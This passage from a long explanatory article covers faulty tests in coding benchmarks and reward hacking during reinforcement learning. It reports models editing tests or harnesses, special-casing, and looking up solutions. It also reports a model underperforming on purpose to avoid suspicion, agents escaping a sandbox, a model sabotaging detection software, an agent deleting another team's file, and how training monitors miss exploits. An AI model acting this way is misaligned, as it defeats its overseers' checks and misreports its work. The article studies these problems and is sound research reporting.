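| Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

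These rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests, so SWE-bench Verified has no single false-positive rate. The last row is closest to the situation of a policy in training, which doesn't see the reference fix. The right-hand column is the safer measure of wrong code, because a valid fix can differ from the reference in cases the issue doesn't mention.

An attack shows what the tests permit, not what a model does when it is trying to solve the task. Rajan therefore also examined attempts that developers had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The developers had kept only attempts whose changes passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these changes, leaving out any that matched the reference fix:

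- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) differed on a case that the issue described.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes in the judgement of Claude Opus 5.5, which classed 91 of the other differences as harmless and 18 as unclear.

One wrong fix loaded only 400 of a program's 589 lexers, the components that split source code into tokens. Another removed security checks from a login service. The harmless differences included ordering and formatting. In 15 of the harmless cases, the model's change followed the issue more closely than the reference fix, so a reference fix can also be a faulty standard.

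Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same 169 cases without seeing these verdicts. It marked 56 of the 60 fixes already judged wrong as wrong, along with 32 others. The estimate is therefore 6.4% if we count only the cases both models marked wrong, and 10.5% if we count every case either model marked wrong. Using similar methods, Rajan judged 5.4% of passing changes wrong in data from R2E-Gym, another collection of repository tasks, and 2.3% in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces.

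No person labelled any of the training cases. Models from one family wrote the test inputs and gave all the verdicts, so they could share the same blind spots. A person read the 25 passing changes from the Sonnet 4 attack and judged that eight of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had accepted a clear cheat. Those tasks come from only two projects, and the 873 changes come from 12 projects that Rajan did not choose at random. The scripts can also miss differences, and they measure only behaviour, so a project's maintainers could still reject a change that passes them all.

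Rajan also looked at how the models in 134 public SWE-bench submissions did on these tasks. Their solve rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could cheat on than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap disappears in a comparison with other tasks whose tests Sonnet 5.5 could pass by any means, so the models seem to have done better mainly because these tasks were easier to pass, rather than because they cheated.

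### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI audited tasks that models had failed, so it mostly found tests that reject correct code. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features it didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

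One task from pylint, a Python linter, is to show type information in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three issues that the original developer fixed at once, but the model receives the description of only one.

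OpenAI also found that a model can pass such tests by remembering the original project. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Training on this task would reward remembering Django's history more than solving the problem.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark, and the rest of the benchmark may contain more. Brand and Denain (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, had made a lower estimate the year before in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, found 14 invalid, and estimated from this that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty.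 OpenAI looked at more tasks and used more reviewers, which probably explains much of the difference.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. After investigator agents examined the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 to be broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

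Most of the faults were of four kinds, which the leap-year function can illustrate:

| Fault | Leap-year example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require the name `is_leap_year`, which the request doesn't give | Rejects correct code |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests expect an error message for negative years, which the request doesn't mention | Rejects correct code |
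| Low-coverage tests | The tests try only 2023 and 2024 | Accepts wrong code |
| Misleading prompt | The request says that every fourth year is a leap year, but the tests expect false for 1900 | Rejects code that follows the request |

The human reviewers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Low coverage is harder to notice because it lets wrong code pass, and reviewers have less reason to look for a problem when an attempt passes.

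OpenAI attributes many of these faults to where the tasks come from. A developer writes the tests in a pull request to check their own change, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers. The developer has no reason to make the tests accept a different solution written by someone who sees only the issue.

### Repairing the tests

To address low coverage, Rajan had a model write more tests for the SWE-bench tasks whose existing tests had accepted wrong changes. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one checked for the opposite of the behavior described in the function's documentation. Adding these tests to the reward would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

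Asking another model to check the new tests was not much better. In Rajan's experiments, a model judged whether each new test would block the wrong change it was meant to catch. Of its positive verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and only 31 of those were right. In the version without a check against the reference fix, the model reported that seven of eight faulty tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

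Rajan's later system keeps a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the known wrong fix fails it. The system produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each test therefore accepts the reference fix, but it could still reject a different correct solution. The system also blocks only wrong fixes that someone has already found.

Tests can still accept wrong code after extensive repairs. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then tried to find wrong changes that would pass the tests on a sample of 100 tasks from the new version, and it succeeded on 23.

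Discarding a faulty task can take less work than repairing it, especially for developers who have hundreds of thousands of others. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team used an agent to find and discard SWE-Universe tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. Some of the faulty tasks referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests required the output to contain the original developer's spelling mistakes.

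The Qwen team compared the agent's answers with human labels using F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. Given examples and the reference fix, the agent scored 90.8 at judging whether the instructions were clear and 81.2 at judging whether the tests matched them. Matching is harder to judge because the agent has to work out what the tests check. Despite the agent's errors, training with the filter improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro.

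### An experiment in which weak tests did little harm

The Qwen result combines the effects of unclear instructions, false positives and false negatives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) isolated the effect of weak tests in an experiment on MBPP. Before running the experiment, Zhang registered the main hypotheses and the size of effect that would count as harmful.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 tasks in two groups of five 400-step runs, which differed only in the tests used for rewards. One group used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang then scored all the models on 292 other tasks, using the larger kind of test suite.

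The models trained with the larger suites did only 0.20 percentage points better. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the threshold for harm. The models trained with the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training, so the weaker tests inflated the reward without making the models noticeably worse.

Some of that extra reward went to wrong code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests and failed the larger suite, and found that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the larger suite, including tests that rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. The share judged wrong started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang identified more of these faults. Counting failures on a larger suite can therefore greatly exaggerate the number of false positives.

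The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones did not grow over the 400 steps. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although for one of them the data were too sparse to rule out moderate growth. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, all the passing programs were wrong. In the rest, at least one correct program passed and earned the same reward as any wrong ones that passed.

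Zhang also found a way to predict, with little computation, which tasks would produce false rewards. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang measured the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards during training. Repairing the test suites of 18 tasks would have removed about half of the false positives.

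This is good evidence that weak tests don't always ruin training, but the experiment left little room for harm to appear. Even with the larger suites, the models gained only about two points on the new tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the improvement. The models were small, the tasks were short and both suites contained errors. In He and colleagues' contest experiment, better tests showed a clear benefit only when the model had ten attempts per problem.

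The results also fit those of Egashira and colleagues. In their arithmetic task, a single word earned the reward on every problem, so the model only had to learn it once. In MBPP, each weak test suite accepts different mistakes. A policy that learns to ignore century years gains nothing on a task about sorting lists. It would gain much more from a trick that works on every task, such as changing the test files.

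## When models learn to exploit the tests

The divisible-by-4 program passes weak tests, but it is an attempt at the leap-year rule. A model can also pass without working on the rule at all, for example by rewriting the tests or looking up the answer online. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team treats this kind of reward hacking as a special case of the false positive. The policy bypasses the tests, whereas ordinary false positives come from gaps in them.

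### From a lucky pass to a habit

Suppose a task is so hard that every honest attempt fails, but 1% of rollouts delete the failing test and pass. About 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one of these rollouts. If a group contains exactly one, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives each of the other seven −0.38. The shortcut becomes slightly more common, so it appears in more groups and training reinforces it more often. Once 10% of rollouts use it, it appears in 57% of groups, and at 30% it appears in 94%. The research group Geodesic calls this pattern "rich-get-richer dynamics" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

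The advantage shrinks as the shortcut spreads, and once every rollout uses it, nothing pushes the policy back toward honest work.

How quickly a shortcut spreads also depends on how often honest attempts are rewarded. If they pass 90% of the time, a trick that always passes has only a small advantage. If the tests reject correct code, the trick may be the only way to get any reward. Overly strict tests therefore waste computing power and can also train the policy to stop attempting honest solutions.

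A shortcut has to appear in some rollout before training can reinforce it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this with simple games in which a key usually works and a hammer is sometimes the better choice. The models first learned from text in which the hammer was rare. When it appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions, the models in nine out of ten training runs with small groups learned to switch to it at the right times. When it was rarer still, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened the habit of using the key.

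In one run, the probability of switching to the hammer under a particular rule rose by 93 percentage points, although the model had never tried the hammer under that rule during training. The hammer was the right choice in these games, so the experiment isn't about cheating. But if a shortcut spreads the same way, a model could start using it on tasks where the shortcut has never earned a reward.

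### What the shortcuts target

The simplest shortcuts target the inputs in the tests, which programmers call special-casing. For example, a leap-year function could list the tested years with their expected answers and return anything for other years. Special-casing works best when the policy can read the tests, though detailed error messages can also reveal expected results.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, and found two subtler ways of exploiting the tests. Some programs counted how many times a function had been called and changed its answer accordingly. Others returned an object instead of a number, and defined it to equal whatever the test compared it with.

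Other shortcuts change the tests or the harness, the software that runs them and reports the result. The policy can delete a test, edit an expected value, or make the harness report success regardless of what happened. Zhong and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the function that measures time, so the scoring program recorded a false running time. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 kinds of reward hacking in code. In one of its examples, the assistant deals with slow code by changing the time limit.

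The policy can also look for the published solution. Repository tasks are especially vulnerable because the original fix is usually public, in the project's version history, on GitHub or in a newer release.

Hidden tests aren't completely safe either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

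### Which shortcuts earn more reward

The Qwen team had a model review the rollouts of Qwen-Turbo on its training tasks and record what happened in each one. The team had already trimmed version histories and restricted network access, as it usually does. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred and how often those rollouts passed. Of all rollouts, 59.99% passed.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
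|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's version history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Writing the fix around the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Altering the evaluation harness | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Altering the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

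Retrieving the solution was one of the rarer behaviours, but it had the highest pass rate and accounted for about 5% of all passes. The pass rate for looking up a fix elsewhere was slightly above average, and the rates for the other five behaviours were below average. The Qwen team concludes that its precautions had removed much of the benefit of shortcuts that depend on leaks in the environment, but that actively searching for the answer still helped.

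This is probably right about retrieval, but the low pass rates don't prove that the other shortcuts were useless. A model may alter the harness mainly when it is stuck. Suppose honest attempts pass 80% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one. On the hard task, a tenth of the rollouts tamper with the harness, and 40% of those pass. That is below the 51% average across both tasks, even though tampering doubles the chance of passing the hard task. GRPO compares rollouts only within the same task, so it would reinforce tampering.

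### Penalising the shortcuts

To stop Qwen-Turbo from learning these behaviours, the Qwen team added a monitor to the training. It works in a loop:

1. The system logs each rollout's commands, network access, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final change.
2. The monitor compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged fix.
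3. If a pattern matches, the trainer applies a penalty to tokens in the rollout, which reduces the reward for the shortcut.
4. At intervals, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent rollouts, with priority for those that passed or triggered the monitor. The team adds any new shortcuts that keep recurring to the list.

The last step matters because a stronger policy can find tricks that nobody saw at the start. Without the monitor, the share of passes without a flagged shortcut fell sharply late in training, but the reward didn't show this decline because the pass rate stayed high.

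The next table compares the models trained with and without the monitor. A pass is "clean" if the rollout didn't trigger the monitor, and the last column adds the clean and flagged passes together.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with | Flagged passes, without → with | All passes, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
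| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

On average, flagged passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56% of rollouts, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the model that exploited the tests would have ranked higher on an ordinary leaderboard.

The rise in clean passes seems to have come mostly from the monitored model attempting more tasks honestly, and doesn't necessarily mean that it had become better at programming. Among rollouts that didn't trigger the monitor, the pass rate was about 65% without monitored training and about 61% with it, though these groups may contain tasks of different difficulty.

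A larger uncertainty is that the monitor used to identify clean passes also penalised the model during training. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by using ones the monitor misses, and either would raise the number of clean passes. The reviewing agent makes the second outcome less likely, and a monitor that reads commands is harder to mislead than one that relies on the model's explanations. Still, having people or an unrelated monitor examine a sample of the clean passes would be a stronger test.

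Other measurements suggest that automatic monitors can miss a lot of reward hacking. Deshpande and colleagues built a set of 517 coding sessions, 249 of them honest, and asked models to find the reward hacking. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on detection when it judged sessions separately and 63% when it could compare several. Zhong and colleagues found that model-based monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheating attempts on short programming problems, but only 42 to 65% on repository tasks. Stronger models may do better now, though the models they monitor have also improved.

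A model can also adjust its answer to avoid detection. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes the model gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitting a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Tests that no honest program can pass

It's often hard to tell from a finished program whether the model exploited the tests. ImpossibleBench avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. Zhong and colleagues took problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests in one of two ways:

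- A one-off change alters a single expected result. For the leap-year function, a test might expect true for 1900 although the instructions give the full Gregorian rule.
- A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so the suite expects both true and false for 1900.

The researchers told the models not to modify the tests, and to follow the instructions if the tests contradicted them. A model that obeys will always fail the tests, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on both the reference fix and the unchanged code, and discarded any task where either passed.

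GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, which need only a short program. When they cheated successfully on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mix of methods.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models read the tests without changing them restored the scores and stopped them from editing tests, but not from special-casing. When models could submit several times and see which tests failed, their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their cheating rate on the conflicting tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%.

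The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt, which told it to implement the specification and pass all the tests. With a prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, the rate fell to 1%. For o3, the same change reduced cheating from more than 85% to 33%.

The 92% figure is weak evidence of a disposition to cheat, because that prompt contained two instructions that couldn't both be followed. The SWE-bench results are more worrying, since GPT-5's rate was 54% with the strict prompt and only rose to 66% with a looser one. Repository tasks are more complicated, so a model may sometimes miss the contradiction, but editing the tests broke an explicit instruction even then.

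### How often current models cheat

The models in ImpossibleBench are more than a year old. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published newer figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The table shows some of the results.

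| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models in the test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

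These rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, since Gray Swan's tasks can be completed without cheating and its definition of cheating is broader. That definition covers tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't file a report. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, though it also sells private evaluations to AI companies.

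Developers usually add safety training before release, so we can infer little from a released model's low cheating score about how often it exploited tests during training. The score does show that it's possible to train strong coding agents that don't cheat often.

Measured rates of cheating also depend on how researchers detect it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploitable weaknesses in command-line tasks so that software can record when a model uses one. No person or model has to judge each run, but the method counts only the planted exploits.

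Models that rarely cheat on ordinary tasks may cheat more in other settings. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (July 2026) reported results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which every model tried to cheat on some cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often didn't admit it.

That month, a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer, according to Faisal.

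### From exploiting tests to other misbehaviour

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic examined whether learning to exploit tests affects a model's behaviour in other situations. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to exploit coding tests, either through additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments that Anthropic had used to train Claude models and knew to be exploitable.

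The model learned to exploit the tests, as expected. At the same point in training, it began to do worse on evaluations that had nothing to do with passing tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a cooperative answer. In another evaluation, the model worked on software for detecting reward hacking and tried to sabotage the software in 12% of attempts. Ordinary RLHF on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it continued to misbehave in agent tasks.

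In some runs, the researchers then added a single line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still exploited the tests in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. This technique is now known as inoculation prompting.

The rewards and the exploits were the same in both versions, so passing tests dishonestly can't by itself account for the wider effect. A likely explanation is that reinforcing an act the model represents as forbidden also reinforces a general tendency to do forbidden things. If the prompt permits the act, reinforcing it strengthens that tendency much less. Similarly, bluffing in a card game doesn't usually make a person dishonest outside it.

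The experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen in realistic training, but not how common it is, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose environments where the exploits would work. Inoculation prompting does not remove the exploit, so the model may still write code that passes tests without working. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour. Anthropic returned to the subject in August 2026, and Faisal reports that models that had learned to cheat in training again went on to more serious misbehaviour.

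Cheating can also spread between models without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% cheated before seeing any work from others. That rose to 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% for agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that hadn't.

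Most of Vaid's agents copied the cheat after reading it, even when it was labelled as rejected. Their parameters didn't change. But if agents share their work during reinforcement learning, one cheat could spread widely enough for training to reinforce it quickly.

### Reward-seeking

A model that exploits a test may have learned only that one trick, or it may have learned more generally to work out what the grader rewards and do it. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call the second case reward-seeking, and define it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

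Reward-seeking is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour. If the grader rewards a correct leap-year function, a reward-seeking model and a model aiming to help the user will both try to write one. Telling the model in the prompt that the grader prefers something else doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because the model may recognise the conflict as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the code that users would prefer.

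The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described invented preferences. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader prefers one way of building lists in Python and that users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between them:

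gap = (rate of style f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (rate of style f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that favoured users would have a negative gap. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a rate already close to 0 or 100% can't move much further.

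The documents had to set the two sides against each other because, in early experiments that described only one party's preference, models often assumed that the others agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The two-sided documents correctly revealed whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

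Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved copies of o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later copies favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law more than earlier copies did. Comparisons that left out the grader changed little over the run.

They also tested a higher-stakes conflict, in which the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

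| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late copy had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief that honesty earns reward. This change of belief made the model much more honest, which a developer could find encouraging, but honesty that depends on what the grader rewards could disappear when the model believes no grader is present.

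The method also measured an average shift toward the grader of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 in a version trained to exploit tests. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that test exploitation can change more than how a model handles tests.

The o3 copies weren't released products, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Højmark and colleagues matched the two sides' documents for length, variety and tone, but note that the documents might still favour one side in ways they didn't notice. Their results also come from coding environments, where reinforcement learning is heavy and visible tests often contain clues about the grader.

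### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A narrow trick earns reward only where it works, but looking for whatever the grader checks could help on every task.

Suppose a model can get up to 10,000 rewards during training. In a single environment, it could get all of them with a narrow trick. If the rewards are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one can get it at most 100, while a strategy that works in all of them can still get it 10,000. The general strategy can therefore become more common than the trick, even if it starts out much rarer.

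*Physics of RL* works through this argument in a simplified mathematical model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be before reward-seeking dominates. This threshold is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a more formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and other Apollo researchers wrote the paper with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They tested the framework in several training set-ups and argue that such measurements provide a common basis for testing claims about training that have so far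 been mostly qualitative.

Training on varied tasks teaches a model a wider range of programming skills and makes narrow tricks less effective, but it may also favour reward-seeking, where the model learns what its graders check and aims for that. Understanding what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it earns as much reward when the graders are accurate. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader's verdict differs from what the user wants, so errors in the tests would matter more than the variety of tasks.

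### Persistence and unclear instructions

Much of the behaviour in this section has less troubling explanations. One is over-persistence, where a model keeps pursuing a goal when it should stop. All-or-nothing rewards encourage this because giving up earns no more than a bad fix. A model trained this way might edit a test simply because everything else had failed.

ImpossibleBench offers some support for this explanation. Zhong and colleagues let the models stop and ask for human help if a task was faulty. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so not every model cheats just because it keeps trying and has no acceptable way to stop.

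Users also report models exploiting tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a model labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering. Nobody verified the events. The figures probably understate hidden exploits, because users are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a special-cased test.

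Models may also exploit tests because their instructions are unclear. In ordinary programming, tests are often the most precise statement of what a project needs, so a developer who finds that a test contradicts a short description may reasonably trust the test. Prompt wording had large effects in ImpossibleBench, which suggests that models often have to guess whether the test or the description takes priority.

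Clearer instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. The strictest prompt, which prohibited cheating in detail and warned that it would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and four cheated more with a prohibition than without one. Models also cheated differently, with fewer web searches for solutions and more probing of the systems that ran the test.

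The o3 experiments are the hardest to explain as persistence or confusion. A persistent model might break a promise in order to finish its task, but persistence gives it no reason to switch from single to double quotation marks because a grader prefers them, since both work equally well in Python. Confusion is also a poor explanation, because the documents clearly stated what each side wanted.

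## Rewarding architecture and maintainability

A model can solve a task honestly, pass every test and still leave code that is hard to change. Suppose a booking system has to check for leap years in twelve places. One model writes the rule once, as a function, and calls it from all twelve. Another copies the rule into each place. The two programs behave identically, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart, and GRPO gives them the same advantage. If the company later adds historical dates from the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year was a leap year, a programmer can add the new rule to the first program in one place but has to add it to the second in all twelve.

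### Value that depends on later changes

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed a criterion for dividing a program into modules, the parts that programmers can write and change separately. Each module should hide a design decision that is likely to change, so that the rest of the program can stay as it is when the decision does change. A good division, on this view, is one that makes likely changes cheap. A rough formula for the cost of a design is:

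expected cost = cost of writing it now + Σ p · c

The sum runs over possible future changes, where p is the probability of a change and c is the effort of making it with this design. Suppose a design that can handle any calendar takes four extra hours to write, and would save 20 hours if the company needed a second calendar. The extra work is worthwhile only if the chance of needing one is above 20%. When the reward is given, the change hasn't happened yet, and the tests measure neither p nor c. Rewarding flexibility for its own sake would also be a mistake, because the four hours are wasted if nobody asks for a second calendar.

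*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example. An agent builds a tool for searching source code, at first only in Python files. Later requests add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. The agent can pass the first version's tests whether it scatters Python-specific code throughout the tool or puts each language behind a common interface. But if it scatters the code, it will have a lot to rewrite each time a language is added, whereas with a common interface it mostly has to add new code.

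### What maintainers reject

METR (2026) measured how often a project's maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes its tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues.

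The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would a real pull request, and METR did not tell them who had written it. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection. The agents had no instructions to include proper tests, so METR told the maintainers not to require them.

Maintainers can disagree about the same code, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

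After this adjustment for noise in the maintainers' decisions, their scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The maintainers' unadjusted acceptance rate for human patches was 68%. If every human patch deserved to be merged, their verdicts would have a false-negative rate of 32%, so a trainer who paid maintainers for verdicts to use as rewards would still have a noisy verifier.

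The maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't fix the issue or contains a bug.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

Only the last of these is about maintainability. The others are ordinary false positives, which better tests could catch, so quality problems account for only part of the 24.2 points. The mix of failures also changed between models. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

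The gap also varied by project. METR reports 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, some of this variation may come from the individual reviewers.

METR's comparison disadvantages the agents because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally receives comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems. The maintainers may also have recognised human patches already in their projects, which would raise the 68% baseline and make the adjusted gap too large. The study includes no model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025.

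### Newer models

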